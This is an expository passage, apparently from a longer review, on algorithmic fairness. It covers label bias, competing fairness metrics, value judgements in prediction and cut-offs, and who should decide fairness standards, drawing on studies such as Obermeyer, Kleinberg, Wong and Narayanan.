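The scores are still perfectly calibrated on the records, but a score of 0.6 now means a 60% chance of success in A and a 90% chance in B. If the model gave finer scores and the programme set its cut-off at 0.5, an applicant from A would need a 50% chance of success to get in, while an applicant from B would need 75%. Calibration on the records therefore results in a stricter standard for B, which no audit that relies on the same records would detect.

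With 1,000 places, the programme already takes every high scorer, so knowing the truth would not change whom it admits. With 500 places, a lottery among the high scorers, who all look alike on the records, would admit about 400 from A and 100 from B, of whom 330 would succeed. Someone who knew the truth would take all 200 from B and fill the other 300 places from A, and 360 would succeed. Better records would therefore help both group B and the programme.

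*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports a similar experiment on real datasets. The researchers relabelled some of the disadvantaged group's positive cases in the training data as negative. This damaged fairness considerably more than reducing the group's share of the data did.

Faulty labels can also mislead people who monitor a performance gap between groups, and an engineer who works to close the apparent gap could widen the true one. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) studies software that outlines objects in pictures. The researchers deliberately corrupted the labels for one subgroup to compare the apparent performance gap with the true one. On a dataset of faces, raising the corruption level from 50% to 75% reduced the apparent gap from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0%.

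### Are the groups alike underneath?

Most decision-makers don't know how many successes their records miss, so they have to make an assumption. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian argue that this assumption determines which mechanisms are fair. Their argument distinguishes the construct space, which contains the qualities a decision-maker cares about, such as intelligence, from the observed space, which contains what the decision-maker can see, such as a test score, as Cooper (2020) summarises in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*.

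Fairness concerns people's real qualities, but a decision system has access only to their records. One belief is that "what you see is what you get", meaning that differences in the records reflect real differences between people. If so, the system can treat similar people similarly by giving the same decision to everyone with similar records. Forcing selection rates to be equal across groups would then be unfair, because it would give different decisions to people who really are alike.

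The other belief, "we're all equal", is that the groups are alike in the qualities that matter and that any gap between them in the records is a distortion. If so, selecting from each group at the same rate gives similar groups similar results, while treating people with similar records alike carries the distortion into the decisions. Each of these methods is therefore fair under one belief and discriminatory under the other, and no method is guaranteed to be fair under both.

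Error-rate parity and calibration both compare decisions or scores with recorded outcomes, so relying on either means trusting the records. Demographic parity doesn't use outcomes. If the groups really are alike, their true base rates are equal, and the conflict between metrics comes from inaccurate records.

These two beliefs are not the only options. In the example of the supervisors, the records are distorted, but the groups' true base rates also differ, at 50% for A and 30% for B. Selecting both groups at equal rates would therefore do more than correct the records. A person might still favour it, because "we're all equal" can also express the moral view that differences caused by circumstances outside people's control should not count against them. Suppose some applicants from B would fail the course only because they cannot afford childcare. A record of their failure would be accurate,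 and researchers could establish its cause, but their findings would not settle whether the programme should hold the failure against those applicants.

The factual belief can be tested when there is a second, independent measure. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites a study that used mobile phone movements to estimate how often drivers were speeding. Police issued tickets at different rates in different neighbourhoods even after the researchers accounted for speeding. The training programme could similarly ask independent assessors to re-examine a sample of trainees from each group.

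There is no such check for crime in general, because many offences never come to anyone's attention. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied the consequences using data on 25,918 felony arrests in one American county. They trained two models to predict new arrests. One used age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Since nobody could observe actual reoffending, the researchers simulated it under a range of assumptions.

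In a heavily policed area, it takes fewer offences to build up a given arrest record. Suppose a model already uses age and number of arrests. If people in the area offend less than others with the same age and number of arrests, adding the area to the model makes its predictions of actual crime worse, even though it makes its predictions of arrest better. If they offend sufficiently more, adding the area improves predictions of crime too, and the arrest data are compatible with either case.

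Engineers can correct for distorted records only after someone has described the distortion. With the method in *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), the user states how the records depart from the truth, for instance that they are always right for one group but sometimes too unfavourable for the other. The model then learns from the data under that assumption, so two users with different beliefs about the distortion would get different models from the same data.

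### Which groups to compare

Comparing two groups does not measure differences within them. Suppose a programme has equal numbers of applicants from four subgroups: men in A, women in A, men in B and women in B. It admits 60% of the men and 40% of the women in A, and 40% of the men and 60% of the women in B. The programme satisfies demographic parity for both group and sex, because it admits half of A, half of B, half of all men and half of all women. But its admission rate for women is 20 percentage points lower in A than in B.

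Checking every combination of traits quickly leads to tiny groups. Two sexes, five racial categories and four age bands make 40 groups, so 1,000 applicants would leave about 25 in each, few enough for chance alone to produce large gaps between groups.

Ferrara found that standard metrics often flag gaps that are essentially noise in small intersecting groups, while rigid thresholds miss substantial gaps in larger ones. Ferrara's size-adaptive tests identify a "no-power zone", where a group has too few people to draw a conclusion. Someone still has to decide whether to merge such a group with a larger one, which may hide a real harm, or leave it separate, which may make a harm impossible to prove.

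Defining the groups also requires decisions. Obermeyer and colleagues counted patients as black if they identified as black, even if they also gave another race, but as white only if they gave no other race or ethnicity. The rule was sensible for their purpose, though they acknowledge that it prevented them from studying mixed identities. Jacobs and Wallach point out that ideas of race and gender vary between cultures and over time, and warn against guessing people's categories from other data. Evidence can show whether a gap exists between two defined groups, but not which groups have a claim to equal treatment.

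### Differences or ratios

Whether an auditor subtracts or divides can also change which system looks fairest. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, compared ways of ranking five face recognition systems for bias between women and men. They also proposed a third measure, the number of test cases needed to detect the gap statistically. The more cases this takes, the less biased the system. These are the results for three of the systems on white faces:

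| System | Women recognised | Men recognised | Difference | Ratio of error rates | Test cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% | 86.2% | 9.6 points | 1.69 | 279 |
| 4 | 92.7% | 95.8% | 3.1 points | 1.74 | 946 |
| 5 | 95.8% | 98.8% | 3.0 points | 3.46 | 462 |

A different one of the five systems ranks first on each measure. System 5 has the smallest difference, system 1 has the smallest ratio, and system 4 needs the most test cases. System 5 has the largest ratio, even though it fails fewer women and fewer men than either of the other systems in the table.

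*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) argues for comparing groups by ratios rather than differences, on the grounds that a difference ignores how common the harm is. However, *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes that when the lowest error rate is close to zero, even a trivial difference produces an enormous ratio.

A ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a programme admits 90% of one group and 75% of another, the second group's selection rate is 83% of the first's, which would pass a four-fifths test. But the second group's rejection rate is 25%, two and a half times the first group's 10%. The difference is 15 percentage points whichever outcome is counted. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports differences together with ratios where it can, which at least lets readers see when the two give different impressions.

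People can agree on each group's rates and still disagree about whether to compare them using a difference or a ratio. A difference suits someone who wants to know how many extra people a system harms, while someone who cares about how one group's risk compares with another's will prefer a ratio.

### What better data can settle

Many engineers would reply that much of this is ordinary measurement error, which better data can fix without any politics. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves conclude that "label biases are fixable". Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen, clearly support the reply. Their accuracy varies with skin characteristics, and *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* describes the systematic racial bias that results. A laboratory blood test can reveal the error, and nobody needs a theory of justice to want it corrected. The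 supervisors' missing signatures are the same kind of error.

Technical tools can also help with the choice of label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a tool called AEquity on the health-cost case and found that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the data, was enough to identify the least biased of three labels. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues kept cost as the label but left out past costs and demographic details when they trained a model on a synthetic version of the same data. Their model found more patients with serious health needs than a model that included those variables, and it selected more black patients. Both approaches work provided that people have already agreed that the programme is meant to find ill patients.

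The reply is weaker for arrests. Even if people agree that they want to predict crime, no perfect record of crime exists to show how far arrests distort it. Courts that use risk scores therefore have to make an assumption about the distortion, and deciding which way to err is a value judgement. Medical diagnoses can pose the same problem, because they depend partly on doctors' judgement and on who gets to see a doctor.

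Even perfect data would not settle the remaining choices. These include whether a health system should pursue savings or health, whether a training programme should discount the effects of poverty, which groups deserve comparison, and whether to compare them by subtracting or dividing.

Collecting better data also involves a value judgement. Cooper criticises a proposal to make predictions fairer by gathering more information only about disadvantaged groups. In the United States these groups are often under heavier surveillance already, and the proposal would add to it. The training programme would face the same objection if it looked for its missing successes by re-examining only trainees from group B. Re-examining equal numbers from both groups would share the burden, but the same budget would then cover only half as many people from B.

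## Can prediction be left to specialists and values to lawmakers?

A legislature could make many of these choices in advance. It could declare that a care programme exists to treat the sickest patients, name the groups to compare, and leave the rest to engineers. Set out in full, the separation claim behind this arrangement has three premises:

- Specialists can estimate how likely each person is to have an outcome without judging what anyone is owed.
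- Someone with authority, such as a legislature, can state how much each good result is worth and how bad each mistake is.
- The probabilities and the stated values together determine whom to select, so nobody has to make any further value judgement.

If all three premises are true, an engineer can do the job without a view about justice, just as a surveyor can measure land without a view about who should own it. Philosophers of science were debating the premise about prediction decades before anyone applied it to software.

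### Does science itself require value judgements?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgments in accepting and rejecting hypotheses, which is part of their job. No evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want much more evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner set aside the usual arguments that science involves values, such as that scientists choose which problems to study or have personal biases, because opponents could reply that such choices come before the science starts and that biases are lapses from it.

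Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that if Rudner was right about this, scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for active virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The doctor needs to be surer than the vet that the batch is safe, so no single decision to accept it suits both. Applying the doctor's standard to everyone doesn't help, because the vet would then have to reject vaccine that is good enough for monkeys. Jeffrey proposed that the laboratory report the probability that the batch is safe, and that the doctor and the vet each decide whether to use it according to what is at stake for them.

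Scoring software works the same way. A model may give an applicant a score of 0.6, but whoever sets the cut-off decides whether that score classifies the applicant as a future success.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.6 accepts the hypothesis that it is 0.6, and so must again decide whether the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted this among the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also admitted that his view does not match scientific practice, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

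Jeffrey's position works fairly well for a single decision. Suppose an engineer thinks an applicant's chance of success is equally likely to be 50% or 70%. The average gain from admitting the applicant is the same as if the chance were known to be 60%, so the engineer can report 60% without making the decision worse. But the engineer also has to decide whether to release the model or collect more data first, and that decision depends on how much harm the model's errors would do.

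### Values in the data

Douglas argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that values enter even earlier, when scientists turn what they observe into data. In a study completed in 1978, researchers exposed rats to three doses of dioxin and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about the rates of cancer. Experts can reasonably disagree about a borderline slide. If they miss too many tumours, dioxin will look safer than it is and regulation will be too weak, but if they see too many, regulation will be needlessly strict. One of the re-examinations, which industry sponsored, helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

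Following Jeffrey, the pathologists could record how unsure they were about each slide and carry that uncertainty through to the final result. Douglas objects that scientists often don't know their error rates. Epidemiologists, for instance, rely on death certificates, which are particularly unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows exactly how unreliable. She also raises Rudner's point that a scientist must decide to accept an estimate of uncertainty, too. She writes that, to her knowledge, Rudner's critics have not addressed this point, but she overlooks Jeffrey's brief answer.

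In Douglas's account, values help determine how much evidence is enough, but they are not evidence themselves. They matter little when the uncertainty is tiny or nobody can foresee the consequences of a mistake.

Engineers who prepare training data face decisions much like those about the slides. Suppose that among past trainees with a certain record, 60% finished the course, 30% failed it and 10% left early to take a job. New applicants with the same record will score 0.6 if the engineer codes early leavers as failures and 0.7 if they are coded as successes. With a cut-off of two thirds, these applicants get a place only if early leavers count as successes. The engineer could report both scores, but a large dataset may involve many such decisions, and lawmakers are unlikely to review them all.

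The form of a report can also involve a value judgement. If a risk tool reports "low risk" or "high risk" instead of a number, for example, its designers have already decided how much risk counts as high. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right about Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion on pragmatic grounds for scientists who advise policymakers.

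### From probabilities to a cut-off

If the specialists' probabilities are sound, the best cut-off is *c*/(*b* + *c*), where *b* is the gain from a success and *c* is the loss from a failure. It depends only on the ratio of *c* to *b*, so lawmakers can say that a failure is twice as bad as a success is good without putting a figure on either. They can also decide whose gains and losses to include. A lender might count only its own, while a legislature could add the harm to borrowers who default and the opportunity lost by good borrowers who are turned away.

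Jeffrey applies the same reasoning to a skater who is 80% confident that the ice on a lake will hold. If getting wet is as bad as skating is good, the cut-off is 50% and the skater should try the ice. If getting wet were five times as bad, the cut-off would be 83% and the skater should stay on the shore.

For the training programme, suppose there is room for everyone and each success is worth $10,000. Two sets of values lead to opposite policies:

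- If each failure costs $1,000, the cut-off is 1,000/11,000, or about 9%. Even low scorers have a 10% chance of success, so the programme should admit all 2,000 applicants.
- If each failure costs $20,000, perhaps because the trainee loses a year's pay, the cut-off is 20,000/30,000, or about 67%. High scorers have only a 60% chance, so the programme should admit nobody.

If a failure costs between about $1,100 and $15,000, the programme should admit the high scorers and reject the rest. Lawmakers' figures can therefore be rough without affecting the decision. But these figures also determine the gap in selection rates between groups A and B, even though they don't refer to groups. The gap is 60 percentage points when the programme admits only high scorers, and zero when it admits everyone or nobody.

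Stating such values can be enough to undermine a whole policy. Narayanan describes a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson about pretrial detention, the jailing of defendants before trial. They asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does grave harm, so only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool can identify defendants who meet that standard.

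### Why favouring one group need not change the predictor

So far, a success has been worth the same in either group, but lawmakers might want to give more weight to successes in a group that has suffered discrimination. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that this shouldn't change how engineers build the model: "A preference for fairness should not change the choice of estimator."

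Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, prove a general version of this result. They imagine a social planner who makes every decision on society's behalf and has a limited number of places to give out. Suppose the planner counts each success in group B as worth *w* successes in group A. Admitting someone whose probability of success is *p* is then worth *p* if they are from A and *w* × *p* if they are from B. The planner admits people in descending order of this value until the places run out. If the last admission is worth *k*, the cut-off probability is *k* for group A and *k*/*w* for group B.

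Raising *w* lowers the cut-off for B relative to A. It does not change the order of applicants within B, because it multiplies all their probabilities by the same number. Whatever the value of *w*, the planner wants the most accurate ranking within each group and has no reason to exclude a useful feature from the model, even race. Planners with very different values would therefore choose the same predictor.

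The 2018 paper supports this with an empirical example from college admissions, in which including variables such as race could increase both equity and efficiency. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) explains how this can happen when teachers write biased recommendation letters. Suppose 400 applicants have lukewarm letters, 300 from group A and 100 from group B. Teachers underrate students from B, so 60% of these applicants from B would do well at college, compared with 30% of those from A. A model that doesn't use group membership gives all 400 a 37.5% chance of doing well, because 150 of them would. With a cut-off of 50%, the college rejects everyone. If the model does use group membership, the college admits the 100 applicants from B, of whom 60 would do well.

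The result can hold even when the records are biased. Rambachan and colleagues show that the planner should still learn from the records as long as they have some connection with the real outcome. With enough data, the planner can first predict the records as accurately as possible and then adjust those predictions using beliefs about how the records differ from the truth. For instance, if supervisors fail to record a third of group B's successes, the planner multiplies B's scores by 1.5.

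The result depends on several assumptions:

- The planner controls both the model and the decisions.
- The planner knows which outcome matters and has beliefs about how the records relate to it.
- The planner cares about who succeeds, and does not object to the use of traits such as race in making decisions.
- The planner may use different cut-offs for different groups.

In *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Rambachan and colleagues say that the results depend on assumptions that may not hold everywhere. Often nobody has defined precisely which outcome to predict, and a data scientist picks one for convenience. If the makers of the health software used cost only as a stand-in for health, a more careful specialist could have helped. But if hospitals and insurers really cared about cost, the specialist was predicting what they wanted, and their aims conflicted with society's.

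The assumption of control also fails when private firms build the models and some of them want to discriminate. Rambachan and colleagues model a regulator who cannot tell which firms these are and can only forbid the use of certain features. Allowing more features makes predictions more accurate but gives discriminatory firms more ways to screen people out. The best rules then look much like existing discrimination law. If firms must disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule, the regulator can again allow every feature that helps prediction. This second result assumes that people with the same features succeed equally often, whatever their group. Under these conditions, lawmakers can leave prediction to specialists only if someone can inspect the specialists' work.

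A weight on successes also cannot express everything lawmakers might want. In the training programme, with its 1,000 places, changing *w* has no effect until it reaches 6, when a low scorer from B becomes worth as much as a high scorer from A. Above 6, the programme admits everyone from B and nobody from A. Finer scores would make the change more gradual, but a lawmaker still could not use *w* to express that equal selection matters for its own sake. The 2018 paper avoids this problem by letting the planner directly value the disadvantaged group's share of places. Specialists who ask lawmakers for their values therefore have to choose a form for the answer, and some forms leave out values that people hold.

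### Choosing from a chart

Another way to divide the work requires less of lawmakers. Specialists calculate the best available combinations of two goals and plot them as a curve, and the public or its representatives pick a point on it. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of an elite college where admitting more minority students would lower average first-year grades because of unequal schooling. They argue that an algorithm can measure this trade-off precisely, and that people must then choose which trade-off to accept.

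Wilms and Heitz study the Pareto frontier, the set of decision rules that nobody can improve on one goal without doing worse on the other. They prove that, for a wide range of fairness measures, every rule on the frontier applies a cut-off to the probability of success, and that this cut-off can differ between groups. The frontier's position depends on the population and on how people measure success and fairness, not on the software, so the public can use it as a benchmark for any vendor's system. In a test on census data, their frontier was clearly better than the curve that an existing fairness method produced.

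In the training programme, the curve of successes against the gap in selection rates is a straight line from 600 successes with a 60-point gap to 450 successes with no gap.

However, someone has to choose what goes on the axes. If the chart showed the gap in false negative rates, the programme could close that gap by admitting about 588 people from A and 412 from B, and about 494 of them would succeed. Full equality means 106 fewer successes on this chart and 150 fewer on the original. A lawmaker willing to give up 120 successes for equality would choose it on this chart and reject it on the original, even though both charts are accurate.

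The chart also leaves out any policy its designers did not consider. Both curves assume 1,000 places. If the programme funded 300 more places and gave them to low scorers from B, the gap in selection rates would fall from 60 points to 30, and the number of successes would rise to 630. Narayanan criticises the habit of treating budgets as fixed, and notes that researchers have studied measures such as wider outreach much less than the trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

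A point on a curve may also reveal little about how a policy treats people. Wilms and Heitz simulate a treatment that helps people who have a disease and does equal harm to people who do not. They measure unfairness as the gap between two groups in the average benefit to patients. The best rule for reducing this gap below 0.18 turns away the people in one group who are most likely to have the disease and treats those less likely to have it. This narrows the gap by making the better-off group worse off. Someone who saw only the point's two figures might choose this rule and be appalled to learn how it works.

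### Can lawmakers state their values first?

The political scientist Charles Lindblom doubted that officials could state their values in advance. In a 1959 paper on policymaking, which Narayanan applies to algorithms, Lindblom argued that officials compare specific policies, and that the test of a policy is whether they agree on it, even if they cannot agree on what it is for. He considered it a myth that they first agree on their values and then find the policy that best serves them, as textbooks describe.

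Lindblom thought this was unavoidable. How much we prefer one value to another depends on how much of each we already have and what we would have to give up. In the training programme, cutting the gap in selection rates by ten points always means 25 fewer successes. An official might gladly accept that loss to reduce the gap from 60 points to 50 but refuse it to reduce the gap from 10 to zero. No fixed trade-off between successes and a smaller gap describes this official's values, and the official may not discover them until the choice arises.

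This is a serious objection to asking lawmakers for fixed weights before anyone builds a model. It is a weaker objection to using charts, which let officials compare real options. An official could look at several policies, ask for others, and change their mind. But specialists would then draft new options in response to officials' reactions, so the two jobs could no longer happen in sequence. Narayanan accepts something like this, suggesting that people may have to deliberate about values while the model is being built and tested.

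Software still needs an explicit goal. Narayanan warns that if officials do not supply one, the choice may fall to technologists, who lack the authority to make it and may pick whatever is technically convenient. His example is the allocation of organ transplants. Some people want to save as many lives as possible, while others think some patients are more deserving. According to Narayanan, the move to algorithms gave priority to saving the most lives, apparently without much public awareness or debate.

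### When the law requires a single cut-off

Even if officials can state their values, the economists' result requires cut-offs that differ between groups, which the law may forbid. If it does, the planner's values can affect the prediction itself. Suppose the training programme must give everyone with the same score the same chance of a place. With its two scores, it can then equalise selection rates only by using the lottery for all applicants, which produces 350 successes instead of 450. A planner who cares enough about equal selection would therefore discard the predictor, which would never be worthwhile if separate cut-offs were allowed. With more detailed data, the planner might instead remove some features or add a fairness penalty during training.

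The fairness method that Wilms and Heitz tested on census data had no access to the protected trait, but it still learned a rule close to using a separate cut-off for each group. They ask whether such a rule should count as discriminatory if openly using different cut-offs does. A lawmaker who looked only for an explicit group-based rule would find none, even though the model treated the groups differently in practice.

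### How much of the separation survives

Specialists can work separately from lawmakers once someone with authority has decided what to predict, how far to trust the records, which groups and policies to compare, and whether cut-offs may differ between groups. Two lawmakers who disagree about how much equality is worth can then use the same probabilities and the same estimates of each policy's effects.

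Separating prediction from values works best when a better predictor would improve outcomes by almost anyone's values. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a study of pretrial release in New York, which found that better predictions of risk could in principle let courts jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. Courts could instead jail the same number of people and reduce crime by up to 24.7%, according to figures that Narayanan quotes. People who weigh liberty and safety differently could all prefer either result to the existing system, provided they trust the crime records. They would still have to decide how to divide the improvement between reducing detention and reducing crime.

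The separation is weakest in data preparation, where engineers make many small decisions that lawmakers never see. A legislature could require them to record the important ones, such as how they coded trainees who left early, and to report how the results would change if they had decided differently. Lawmakers could then overrule decisions they disliked. But engineers would still have to judge which decisions were important enough to report, and that depends partly on which errors they think matter.

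## Who should choose, and by what process

The separation claim needs someone with authority to state the values that specialists then apply. Wong, in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, observes that researchers usually choose the definition of fairness themselves and rarely consult the public. Wong thinks the choice is a political one, for reasons that come down to four claims:

- Choosing a fairness metric benefits some people and burdens others.
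- Reasonable people disagree about who should bear the burdens.
- Technical expertise cannot settle that disagreement.
- The choice therefore needs public authority behind it.

### Why a metric is a political choice

On the opposing position, which Wong calls the technical view, researchers take an existing idea of fairness, perhaps from discrimination law, and find the best way to build it into software. Wong accepts that this would be enough if everyone agreed on what fairness was. But in the COMPAS dispute, for example, judges and parole officers want a high-risk label to be right as often as possible, while defendants care more about their chance of wrongly receiving one. And if a court releases more defendants to equalise error rates, some members of the public may face a greater risk of crime and call that unfair.

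Researchers could avoid choosing a definition of fairness by taking one from the law. Wong argues that this may not be enough, because software can disadvantage groups that no statute mentions and because legislation is slow to change. The second reason is weaker, since the public process that Wong recommends would also take time.

Wong also appeals to the all-affected principle, an ideal of democratic theory that people significantly affected by a decision should have a say in it, directly or through representatives. Wong doesn't think a simple vote satisfies this principle. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, for example, asked online participants to vote on which features an algorithm could fairly use, and designed the algorithm accordingly. Wong objects that this only adds up preferences, since nobody has to give reasons or respond to anyone else's.

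Wong's alternative comes from health care, where budgets are limited and patients' claims compete. Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed a procedure for deciding which treatments a health plan should cover when people cannot agree on a principle. Wong applies its four conditions to algorithms:

- **Publicity.** Decision-makers publish their choice and their reasons. Wong adds that they must explain in plain language whom the system will help and harm, and that a company that fails to do so has no legitimate claim to use it.
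- **Relevance.** The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people could accept.
- **Revision and appeal.** People can challenge a decision, and decision-makers reconsider it when new evidence or arguments appear.
- **Regulation.** Public regulation ensures that decision-makers, including private companies, meet the other conditions.

Critics of the relevance condition point out that Daniels and Sabin never properly define "fair-minded". Wong therefore suggests a stricter test from the philosopher Badano, which favours the option most acceptable to the people who like it least.

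Suppose a welfare office must choose between two models, and 80% of its applicants belong to a majority group. One model wrongly flags 5% of each group for investigation. The other wrongly flags 4% of the majority and 8% of the minority. If all applicants voted for the model that was better for their own group, the second would win by four to one. It would also wrongly flag fewer applicants overall, at 4.8% instead of 5%. Badano's test favours the first model, because an 8% risk gives the minority a stronger complaint than a 5% risk gives the majority.

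This test protects minorities better than a vote, but it isn't neutral. Giving priority to the people with the strongest complaint is close to the Rawlsian view that Buijsman applies to metrics, and someone who mainly wanted fewer mistakes would reject that priority. Wong's procedure therefore requires some agreement about justice before the discussion starts, though less than the technical view requires.

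### Amazon's delivery areas

Narayanan also argues that these choices belong to politics, using an example from 2016. Amazon had used a data-driven system to choose the neighbourhoods where it would offer free same-day delivery. The company said it based these decisions on efficiency and cost. An investigation found that the service covered less than half as large a share of black residents as of white residents. Narayanan infers that the data reflected segregation, income differences and shopping patterns rooted in past discrimination.

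Narayanan calls the result unjust but is less sure what Amazon should do about it. Someone would have to decide how large a gap is acceptable and how far one company should make up for centuries of injustice.

Suppose the service reaches 80% of a city's white residents and 35% of its black residents (invented figures). Demographic parity would require Amazon to close the 45-point gap. Another metric, comparing only neighbourhoods with the same number of orders per square kilometre, might show no gap, and both calculations could be correct. Narayanan says that researchers can devise a definition to support almost any answer, and that the question should be settled through "democratic politics", which includes public debate as well as elections.

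Narayanan suggests that people treat such questions as technical because technical language offers "a back door for values". Redistribution is a bitterly partisan subject in the United States, and progress on it is slow. Advocates who present it as an engineering problem, or as a matter of enforcing existing discrimination law, seem to avoid the political fight. Narayanan thinks this only postpones the fight, and cites a 2017 warning from the researcher Solon Barocas that many fairness projects might be affirmative action in disguise and would meet resistance once people noticed.

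This argument is partly strategic. A policy the public dislikes may not last, however well philosophers defend it, so Narayanan wants scholars to work on changing public opinion. But unpopularity does not make a policy wrong, and a company could have good reasons to close a gap that most of its customers would be content to leave.

### Objections to leaving it to the public

If fairness is left to democratic politics, majorities may disregard minorities. Narayanan reports that redistributive policies remain broadly unpopular in the United States, so groups with a history of discrimination could get very little. A common response is to give people rights that courts enforce even against a majority.

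Courts can rule out some options. In the example of the two welfare models, a judge might forbid the one that wrongly flags twice as many of the minority, but probably would not say whether 5% is an acceptable rate of wrongful investigation or how much the office should spend to reduce it. Judges also disagree about what equality requires, and some might strike down laws that address racial disparities, as Banks et al. fear. Elected legislatures also wrote many of the rights that courts enforce, including those in the Civil Rights Act. So rights limit what a majority may choose, but usually leave it with several options.

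Another practical objection is that legislators can agree that nobody should discriminate, but software needs an exact cut-off, and somebody in an agency or company ends up choosing it. This is a good reason not to expect elected representatives to set every number, but they can still decide the most contested questions, name the official responsible for the rest, and ask to see the results. As Lindblom argued, officials often discover their priorities by comparing actual policies, so they may judge a number better once they know its effects. Legislators can also change their minds, as Colorado's did about the state's law against algorithmic discrimination.

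Private companies already make many of these choices, and few people think the public should vote on every delivery route. The all-affected principle covers only significant effects, so it applies more clearly to a loan or a prison sentence than to a parcel that arrives a day later. The Amazon case is therefore a fairly weak example of a decision that needs public authority. A lender that uses a model to decide who can buy a home would be a stronger example.

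Leaving the more serious choices to companies has had mixed results. Narayanan describes several cases in which companies fixed or dropped a discriminatory system, including a résumé screener that Amazon scrapped because of gender bias, but says none of this would have happened without public scrutiny and legal pressure. Sellers of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let independent auditors check whether the products can predict who will do the job well. Wong notes that companies answer directly to their shareholders and only indirectly to the people they score, which is why the procedure includes regulation.

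The most fundamental objection is that some answers may be correct however people vote. If a majority decided that a black patient's illness should count half as much as a white patient's, the decision would still be wrong. If Hedden's argument about the coins is sound, no vote could make equal false positive rates a requirement of fair prediction. So the claim that expertise cannot settle the disagreement is too strong, because philosophers can expose bad arguments and statisticians can show that some metrics cannot all be satisfied at once.

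Wong's argument assumes that at least some of the competing choices are equally justifiable, but a narrower version holds without that assumption. Even people who believe there is one right answer disagree about what it is, and a city with a welfare budget still has to act. If the process is fair, people who lose the argument have a reason to accept the decision even though they think it is mistaken.

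### Asking people what they prefer

If the public should have a say, a survey seems an easy way to give it one. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) looked for the metric that best matched lay people's judgements in a criminal justice scenario and a medical one. Demographic parity, the simplest of the definitions, was the best match in both. It remained so when the researchers told participants about the more complicated definitions and made those definitions easier to evaluate.

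Research on loans from the same period produced a different result. *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2018) describes two online experiments that compared three definitions, and a later version by Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2020) describes three experiments. Participants tended to prefer what the researchers call calibrated fairness, which means dividing money in proportion to each applicant's likelihood of repaying. An applicant with an 80% chance of repaying would get twice as much as one with a 40% chance. Despite its name, calibrated fairness differs from calibration, which concerns the accuracy of scores. The researchers also varied whether participants knew the applicants' race or, in the later version, their gender, and found some support for affirmative action.

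These studies offered people different options in different settings, so their results don't contradict each other. But a lender and a court that each cited "what the public thinks is fair" could adopt different rules. It's also unclear how well participants understood the options. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020) raised the question of whether people outside the field understand the definitions well enough to criticise them.

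A more recent study, *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026), gave participants much more time and freedom. The researchers met individually with 30 people who had no AI expertise, for nearly two hours each. Participants examined a model that rated people's credit as good or bad, using a dataset of 1,000 people. They chose which features, such as age or gender, to check for fairness, picked a metric for each, and set the most unfairness they would accept. They could use any of eight ready-made metrics or invent their own.

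The researchers analysed the choices of 26 participants. Six used the same metric or combination throughout, while the other 20 used different ones for different features. The participants made 128 pairings of a feature with a metric. The most popular metric, with 31 pairings, was counterfactual fairness, which requires that a decision stay the same if only one feature of the person, such as age, changes. Nobody chose demographic parity, and participants invented their own metric 28 times, mostly by combining existing ones.

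Participants also looked beyond the groups that discrimination law protects. Fifteen of the 26 wanted to check whether the model was unfair to people depending on whether they had given a telephone number. They also set strict limits. For counterfactual fairness by age, they accepted an average deviation of 6%, compared with the 10% or 20% that developers often allow. However, the question about limits did not mention any drawbacks of strict limits, such as fewer loans or more defaults. Someone who asks for near-perfect fairness might accept less if it raised everybody's interest rate.

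The study recruited only 30 people. All but one had a university degree, and 19 were aged 20 to 30. The researchers also left out four people who thought a fair model was one that used the right information to judge whether an applicant could repay. This made sense for a study of how people assess outcomes, but those four may have been rejecting the idea that fairness depends on comparing outcomes between groups. The study is good evidence that thoughtful people do not naturally settle on one metric, but a sample this small and unusual can't reliably show how common each view is in the wider population.

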